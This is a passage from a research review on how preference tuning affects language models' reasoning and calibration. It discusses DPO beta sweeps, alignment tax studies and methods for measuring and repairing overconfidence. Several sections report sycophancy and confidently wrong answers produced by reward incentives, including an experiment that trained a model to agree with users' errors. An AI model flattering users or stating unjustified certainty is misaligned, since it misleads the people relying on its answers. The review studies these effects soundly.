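| 0.020 | −0.02 | 2.67 | 5.0 | 250 |
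| 0.100 | −0.38 | 2.47 | 8.3 | 83 |

The logic score was positive at only three values of β, between 0.008 and 0.012. Pollanen compares this to a phase transition, like water freezing. The other two models showed no such sudden change. In LLaMA-2-7B, the preference margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 runs, so a developer who chose the run with the largest margin would tend to get a low logic score.

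The narrow band of positive scores is weak evidence of a switch. When Pollanen repeated the run at β = 0.006 with five random seeds, the logic score had a standard deviation of about 0.13. The scores between β = 0.008 and 0.02 range from −0.06 to 0.16, so chance could easily explain their changes of sign. The wider rise from about −0.65 to around zero and the later fall to about −0.4 are too large to be explained by chance.

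With only three logic probes, the average also depends heavily on each one. At β = 0.01, one syllogism scored 2.38, the other −0.62 and the ordering problem −1.62. Arithmetic scores stayed clearly positive at every β. The published results do not include scores for the untuned models, so they cannot show whether tuning weakened or improved Mistral's logic.

GSM8K accuracy peaked at β = 0.02. Pollanen describes the logic score there as strongly negative and concludes that the benchmark hides a loss of reasoning, but the published score is −0.02, which is practically zero. Even a large disagreement between the two scores might only mean that three questions about preferred answers are a poor guide to whether a model can work through a mathematics problem.

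### What a larger beta means

Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to satisfy the preferences, because β multiplies the margin in the DPO loss. But in the objective from which DPO is derived, a larger β penalises moving away from the reference model more strongly. Kim and colleagues tested values from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that a larger β usually preserved more of the model's general ability.

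Pollanen's reading would make some sense in a short run. At the start of training, the gradient is proportional to β, so a larger β could produce larger steps. But Pollanen used AdamW, which rescales the gradients and so removes most of this effect.

The reported margins may show that the policy's preferences changed most at the smallest values of β, where the pressure was supposedly lowest. Common DPO software multiplies the margin by β before reporting it, and Pollanen does not say whether the published figures include that factor. If they do, dividing by β gives the preference margin itself, which falls from about 3,000 nats at the smallest values of β to 83 at the largest.

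The same uncertainty affects the correlation of −0.91, because it compares runs with different values of β, and margins that include different factors of β are not on a common scale. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect, and Pollanen describes LLaMA-2-7B's logic score as frozen throughout the sweep. For Mistral-7B, the correlation between margin and logic was slightly positive, at 0.27, and the run with the best logic score had the second-largest margin of the 13.

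### Losses that persisted

In another experiment, Pollanen tested whether a model recovers when β is lowered. Five Mistral runs trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps. Five others trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. The second group ended with worse scores:

| Probes | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
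| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen calls this hysteresis, a term from physics for a system whose state depends on its history. However, the second group also trained for twice as long. A third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01 would have shown whether the order of the settings mattered or only the amount of training. Lowering β is usually understood to let the model move further from the reference model, so there would be little reason to expect recovery anyway.

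The statistical evidence is also weak. None of the p-values would be significant after a correction for testing three kinds of probe. The results still support Pollanen's advice to run several seeds and to test abilities directly instead of relying on the margin.

### A pre-registered test

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used a stricter design. Yuan fixed the analysis in advance, trained with eight random seeds and used an equivalence test, which can provide evidence that there was no important loss. An ordinary significance test may miss a loss because the experiment is small. The equivalence test counts an ability as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Yuan required this both across seeds and across test items, and also required at least seven of the eight seeds to stay within 5 points individually.

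The model was Qwen3.5-4B, and all the data concerned company filings with the US financial regulator. After supervised fine-tuning, Yuan trained the model for 180 steps on 549 preference pairs, using a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities per token and includes a supervised term. In 378 pairs, the chosen answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened copy without its figures and dates. In the other 171, the chosen answer called the right software tool and the rejected one the wrong one.

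Each of the three test tasks had 160 items:

| Task | Before | After | Change (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a company, section and date from a text | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | Preserved |
| Write a tool call in a fixed format | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | Not shown to be preserved |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | Severe loss |

Tool calls narrowly failed the test because the interval across items reached −5.31. Performance on the sorting task fell with all eight seeds, by 17 to 45 points. Yuan had seen results from two of the seeds in a pilot, but the other six gave the same three verdicts. Only Yuan's own records date the analysis plan, since no outside service timestamped it before the runs.

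The supervised term kept the probability of the chosen answers in the training data almost constant, and at least 96% of the growth in the margin came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. Performance on the sorting task still fell. Yuan did not train a version without the term, so the experiment cannot show whether the term made the drop smaller.

### A collapse that came from the scoring

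Midway through training, extraction scores had also collapsed, mostly because the model had changed how it wrote section names, such as "1" instead of "Item 1" or the reverse. Average accuracy was only 61.6% under exact matching, but 98.8% when Yuan's scoring program accepted both forms. Yuan found this problem in the pilot and set the new scoring rule before the main experiment.

Format errors explain only part of the drop in accuracy on the sorting task. Midway through training, 19.6% of the model's outputs did not begin with one of the five permitted labels, and many of these used invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end, that share had fallen to 10.6%, while the share of valid but wrong labels had risen from 21.7% to 25.8%. Before DPO, the model made errors of any kind on only 6.25% of items, so valid but wrong labels account for at least about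 two-thirds of the final drop.

Sorting requests takes some understanding, but none of the three tasks needs a chain of inferences. The result shows that narrow tuning can badly disrupt a simple choice of label. It does not show a loss of reasoning, and Yuan does not claim one.

Yuan suggests that the damage depends on how much a task's format differs from the long answers in the preference data. A single label differs from them about as much as an answer can. With only three tasks, other explanations are just as plausible. The model had learned the five labels during its short supervised stage, but it could already do the extraction task without supervised examples in that format. DPO kept training the same added weights, and may have overwritten the recently learned labels more easily than the older extraction skill. About half of the extraction items also concerned a company and section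 that appeared in the preference data.

The drop in the probability of correct answers did not predict how much accuracy each task lost. The average log-probability fell by 1.04 nats per token for correct tool calls and by 1.47 for correct category labels, but the sorting task lost almost nine times as much accuracy as tool calling. A correct answer can become much less likely and still be the model's first choice.

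### Preferences between correct and incorrect reasoning

Preference tuning can improve reasoning when the preference pairs are about reasoning. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-Chat write many solutions to each GSM8K training problem. They paired solutions that reached the correct final answer, as chosen, with solutions that reached a wrong one, as rejected. They trained the model with DPO and a supervised term on the chosen solutions, then repeated the process with the tuned model.

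| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 77.8% | 86.7% |

In the first round, accuracy on GSM8K reached 73.1% with the supervised term and 61.8% without it. This fits the earlier finding that DPO can make a chosen answer less likely when it resembles the rejected one, since solutions to the same problem share many steps.

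The training problems for each test came from the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of question. Still, a 26-point gain is hard to reconcile with the claim that DPO necessarily damages reasoning.

Later work from some of the same researchers supports this. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. DPO on solutions from the current policy did about as well as GRPO, and both did better than DPO on a fixed set of pairs. These experiments rewarded correct answers, whereas the mathematics runs by Sahoo and colleagues used reward models trained for general chat.

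### Safety training of reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest losses in reasoning in this literature, but the loss followed supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning. The researchers trained s1.1-32B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, to refuse harmful requests.

One study compared two sets of training examples. Training on examples in which very short reasoning led straight to a refusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by about 31 points. Training on SafeChain, which contains fuller reasoning, lowered accuracy by about 7 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

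The results are good evidence that safety training can damage reasoning, but only indirect evidence about preference tuning. One plausible cause of the damage is that the first dataset taught the model to think briefly about everything. Preference pairs could teach the same habit if their chosen answers contained little reasoning. However, supervised training imitates answers directly, so the size of the effect may be different with preference tuning.

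### Four explanations for a lower score

A fall in a reasoning score can have several causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Explanation | What has gone wrong | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | The model can no longer work out the answer | See whether accuracy stays low with worked examples in the prompt or after brief retraining |
| Changed format | The model gives the right answer in a form the scorer rejects | Grade the same answers by meaning |
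| Answer length | The model skips steps, or reaches the length limit before it finishes | Raise the limit and compare solutions of similar length |
| Unsuitable data | The preference pairs taught habits that conflict with the task | Train on an equal number of different pairs |

Unsuitable data can occur together with any of the other three explanations, because it is a cause of the change and they describe the change itself. It also has the strongest support. Kim and colleagues varied the pairs while holding their number constant, and the decline ranged from almost nothing to 3.5 points. Pang and colleagues' gains show how much the content of the pairs can help, though they also changed the number of training rounds and the loss function.

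Format errors can have a large effect on scores, as Yuan's extraction task showed. They can also affect GSM8K, because some scoring programs look for the final number after a set marker. A model tuned for chat may leave out the marker and end with a friendly sentence, in which case it gets no credit for a correct number. Liu and colleagues and Saeidi and colleagues each report a single GSM8K score per model, so their results don't distinguish these format errors from wrong arithmetic.

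Changes in answer length could raise or lower a model's reasoning score. Written steps help a model with problems it cannot solve at once, so a policy that learns to answer briefly may lose accuracy. A policy that learns to write at length may gain from the extra steps or reach the output limit before it finishes. Kim and colleagues measured the difference in length between the two answers in a training pair, not the length of the model's solutions, so their results do not settle this.

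Lost ability is the hardest to demonstrate. If a few worked examples or brief retraining restored the score, the tuning would have suppressed the ability without destroying it. Yuan's sorting task would be a good place to start because the drop in score was large, appeared with every seed and came mostly from valid but wrong labels. The clearest candidate for a loss of reasoning ability is the seven-point fall in Mistral-7B's GSM8K score, but attributing it to weaker reasoning would first require repeating the runs and regrading the solutions.

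## Does preference tuning make models overconfident?

After tuning, a model can be just as accurate as before but worse at indicating which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A model is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies, for instance if only 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Preference tuning could plausibly cause overconfidence because it concentrates probability on fewer answers, and because people who cannot check an answer may prefer one that sounds confident.

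### Measuring confidence

Researchers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to sum to one, and treat the largest as the confidence. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number or in words. The two measures can differ because the model generates its stated confidence like any other text. For example, a model might give the letter B a probability of 99% and then write that it is 70% sure.

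The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Bin m contains nₘ of the N answers, accₘ is the share of them that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

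| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 95% | 75% | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 60% | 55% | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.14. A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gets 70% of questions right and is always 70% confident has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore often also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

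The ECE also depends on accuracy. If a model is always 100% confident, its ECE equals its error rate, so the ECE falls whenever the model gets more answers right, even though its confidence is as uninformative as before.

### A repair with one number

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In a quick additional experiment, they tested an assistant tuned with the recipe of Bai and colleagues, and its token probabilities appeared to be very poorly calibrated. They then divided the logits by a constant T, the temperature, which changes each option's probability from p to

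p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

The same temperature, 2.5, largely corrected calibration on three tests. It lowers the probability of a model's first choice from 97% to 68% when the other three options start at 1% each, and from 70% to 42% when they start at 10% each.

Changing the temperature never changes the order of the options, so it cannot add knowledge about which one is right. The repair therefore implies that the tuned probabilities still separated answers that were more likely to be right from those that were less likely, and that tuning had mostly exaggerated the differences. Tuning would have had this effect if it had raised every option's probability to the power 2.5 and rescaled the results. Zhang and colleagues' model of typicality bias predicts the same kind of sharpening among equally useful answers, though it concerns whole texts.

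Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort a model's probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot repair. Later results give this warning some support. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested four open models that they describe as tuned with RLHF or DPO. Fitting a separate temperature to each model reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) by 42–60%, but left errors of 0.06 to 0.11. On a science test from outside the fitting data, the temperature fitted for OLMo 2 reduced its ECE only from 0.133 to 0.116.

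Xiao and colleagues chose those four models because they were badly calibrated, so they are not a fair sample of tuned models. They report that the official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests.

### Which stage is responsible?

Comparing a pretrained model with a finished assistant cannot show which stage of training worsened calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the stages separately in LLaMA-7B in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They tested how well the model's token probabilities matched its accuracy at predicting ordinary text, completing the names in Wikipedia descriptions, and answering multiple-choice questions.

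Supervised fine-tuning on instructions generally harmed calibration, and more passes through the data harmed it further. The damage was greater with Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, than with the same number of conversations written by volunteers. The researchers suggest this is because Alpaca's content is less varied. Training only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, did much less harm than training the full model.

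They then applied PPO to the model already fine-tuned on Alpaca, and its ECE did not rise significantly over three passes. This is weaker evidence than it seems that preference tuning does not harm calibration. The PPO stage used LoRA, which they had found to protect calibration. The reward model learned from rankings by GPT-4, which may not favour confident answers as people do. Supervised fine-tuning may also have already worsened the model's calibration, leaving less for PPO to damage.

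As with sycophancy, supervised data written by a preference-tuned model could pass on that model's overconfidence. Comparing training stages would then make supervised fine-tuning look like the source.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six pretrained models with their released assistant versions on MMLU questions. The table gives the ECE of the token probabilities, calculated over all four options instead of only the model's first choice.

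| Model | Pretrained | Assistant, plain prompt | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The error rose in all six models even though their accuracy improved, and it rose more in the smaller model of each family. The chat format added to the error, but most of it was already there with a plain prompt. This is good evidence that post-training as a whole harms calibration, but it doesn't show how much each stage contributes, because each developer combined supervised fine-tuning with other stages and the recipes differ.

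### Reward models that favour high confidence

Examining the reward tests more directly whether preference tuning contributes to overconfidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a line to each answer with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They also added an instruction to the prompt explaining the scale.

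When two copies of the same answer differed only in the score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score. This is reasonable for a good answer, but they had the same preference for answers labelled as rejected in the benchmark. Giving the rejected answer a high score and the chosen answer a low one made the models choose the rejected answer much more often. A DPO-tuned model, used as its own implied reward model, had the same bias.

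The added scores were unrelated to the content of the answers, so they isolate the effect of stated confidence. But reward models rarely see lines like "Confidence: 9" in training, and a bias towards them may not carry over to ordinary phrases such as "I'm fairly sure".

### Two changes to PPO

Leng and colleagues changed PPO in two ways to counter the bias. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins. It uses four versions of each preference pair, with high and low confidence added to both answers, and this loss:

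loss = −E[ log σ( r(y⁺, high) − r(y⁺, low) ) + log σ( r(y⁻, low) − r(y⁻, high) ) ]

The first term trains the reward model to score the chosen answer higher when it comes with high confidence, and the second trains it to score the rejected answer higher when it comes with low confidence.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains a reward r for the rest, and compares it with a running average r̄ of recent rewards:

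adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 2. An answer with a reward of 3 gets 3.8 if the policy states 90% confidence and 2.2 if it states 10%. An answer with a reward of 1 gets 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%.

The table gives the ECE of Llama3-8B's stated confidence when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The "PPO with requests" runs used the original reward model, but a quarter of their single-turn training prompts included a request for a confidence score.

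| Test | Before PPO | Standard PPO | PPO with requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
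| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

Standard PPO lowered this model's expected calibration error (ECE) on four of these six tests, and on five when the model reasoned first, although Leng and colleagues write that standard PPO worsens calibration. Without reasoning, Mistral-7B's ECE rose on five of the six tests, but always by less than 0.02.

Higher accuracy explains some of the falls in ECE. On GSM8K with reasoning, PPO raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and cut its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. In that case, the model stayed almost certain of its answers, and the ECE fell because more of them were correct.

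The comparison between PPO with requests and PPO-M is better evidence about the cause, because the two runs differed only in the reward model. The original reward model gave the higher ECE on all six tests. It also lowered the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.52, so the policy's stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors. When the policy had to state its confidence during training, optimising a biased reward made that confidence less informative.

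Both changes kept accuracy in these tests within 2.5 points of standard PPO's, and scores on two benchmarks of general chat ability also stayed close. Leng and colleagues also added PPO-M's loss to DPO and report that this lowered ECE without reducing accuracy.

The lower ECE does not always mean that the model got better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut the ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.584. The model seems mostly to have lowered its stated confidence on all answers. On SciQ, the AUC fell under both methods.

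PPO-C's formula could also make a model overconfident if training continues for long. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring one point above the running average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below. The expected adjustment is 0.4(s − 0.5), where s is the stated confidence. This is largest when the policy states 100% confidence, although a calibrated policy would state 60%. A squared-error penalty on the stated confidence, known as the Brier score, would make 60% the best choice.

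Neither method uses ground-truth answers, so both are easy to apply to existing preference data. But they tie confidence to the reward model's scores or to the preference labels. If labellers prefer a persuasive wrong answer, PPO-M will train the reward model to score that answer higher when it is stated with high confidence.

### Restoring calibration after tuning

Many developers only have access to the finished model, so Xiao and colleagues looked for a way to fix overconfidence in a model that has already been tuned. They attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse. They think this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

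Their first remedy is to fine-tune the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the correct letter as the target. The supervised loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct letter. The loss is 4.6 when p is 1% and 1.4 when p is 25%, so confident mistakes dominate the training. A second version adds a penalty on the calibration error and also trains on the text of the questions, which raises accuracy further. The table compares the two versions on 2,000 other questions from the same sources.

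| Model | ECE: tuned model | Temperature | First version | Second version | Accuracy: tuned model | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% | 64% | 83% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% | 45% | 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% | 66% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% | 65% | 83% |

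The first version improved both calibration and accuracy, and did little damage to the models' ordinary answers. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new answers to the original models' answers between 46% and 62% of the time. Unlike adjusting the temperature, this method requires training on labelled questions. Xiao and colleagues also tested calibration only on multiple-choice questions.

They explain the second version's higher errors with a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but a model above it can't. They place most preference-tuned models below the threshold, and models with heavy further fine-tuning above it.

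The second half of this account is true by definition, since any perfectly calibrated model with accuracy above the threshold would raise it. There is also no obvious reason for the threshold to be low. A model that is right 83% of the time could give its first choice a probability of 83% on every question, which would make its ECE zero without changing any answer. The trade-off in the experiments is therefore better understood as a difficulty of this kind of training than as a general limit. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for a given model.

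The extra accuracy also did not carry over to the science test, which came from another source. The second version was 15 to 19 points more accurate than the first on questions from the same sources, but the difference on the science test was between −1.4 and +0.1 points.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Some of the overconfidence depends on how people ask about it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed assistant models a question with one of its four possible answers, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. They then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They recorded the confidence in three ways, and in each the models were more confident when the answer stood in their own turn:

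| How the model gave its confidence | Average rise in confidence (points) | Average rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying that the answer is true | 15.8 | 0.098 |
| A percentage | 18.1 | 0.179 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 0.261 |

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, and its confidence rose by 8 to 22 points. The effect also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and questions without listed options.

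Sycophancy should produce the opposite result, since a model that defers to users should be more confident in an answer the user proposes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models trust an answer more because they gave it. In the main experiment, though, the researchers inserted every option, including ones the model would not have chosen, so the result is more about where the answer appears in the conversation than who actually produced it. In the percentage test, they also changed the question's wording from "your answer" to "the answer".

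An easy remedy based on this finding is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it, then ask for a confidence score. This reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Only one of a question's four options is correct, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the model's own turn, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's.

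### Rewarding agreement with errors

Rewarding a model for agreeing with users might also teach it to be sure of false claims, which would damage its calibration even on questions that don't include a user's opinion. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. Sahoo trained the model with GRPO for 750 steps, giving it 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it, and 0.2 for hedging. Words that express certainty could add up to 0.5.

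| Model | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| After training to agree with errors | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

The ECE rose by 0.006 (p = 0.38), which is not good evidence that the training changed calibration, though with 1,000 test questions the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The "collapse" in the title refers to where Sahoo thinks the trend would lead with stronger training. Even a clear rise would have been hard to attribute to sycophancy, because the training also rewarded confident wording.

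Sahoo then applied a correction that is more flexible than temperature scaling because it can also change the order of the options. It reduced the ECE to 0.060 for the original model, 0.037 for the supervised model and 0.042 for the model trained to agree. Sahoo treats the gap between the supervised model and the model trained to agree as a lasting effect of the reward, but after the correction the model trained to agree was still better calibrated than the original.

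### Overconfidence from verifiable rewards

Training can make models more overconfident even when it uses no preference judgements. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. The model's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

The ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, so Ma and colleagues also calculated it using only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. A biased reward model cannot be the cause here, so when a model is trained on both preference and verifiable rewards, its overconfidence may come from either reward.

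They attribute the problem to a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no credit for justified doubt. Under this reward, every optimal policy gives wrong answers zero probability on the training problems. If that certainty carries over to problems the model cannot solve, the model will be confidently wrong. They also claim that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct answer unless the objective rewards variety as well. That claim is too strong, because a policy that divides its probability between two correct solutions earns just as much.

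Ma and colleagues also argue that improving accuracy conflicts with reducing overconfidence. Correct answers tend to have higher confidence, so making them more common raises average confidence, which is already too high. But their proof holds accuracy fixed in calculating the calibration gradient. Suppose 1% of the probability moves from wrong answers with 90% confidence to correct ones with 95%. Average confidence rises by 0.05 percentage points but accuracy rises by a full point, so overconfidence shrinks. The conflict can still arise in practice if the training objective penalises confidence without accounting for the gain in accuracy. On one set of competition problems, two earlier methods that combined both aims in a single objective improved calibration but were less accurate than plain GRPO.

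Their own method has the model state its confidence after its solution and trains the two parts on separate rewards. It rewards the solution for being correct and the stated confidence for matching a target. The target is based partly on the model's success rate over several attempts at the same problem, which would be 62.5% for five correct solutions out of eight. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the method matched GRPO's accuracy, and its average ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the model before reinforcement learning.
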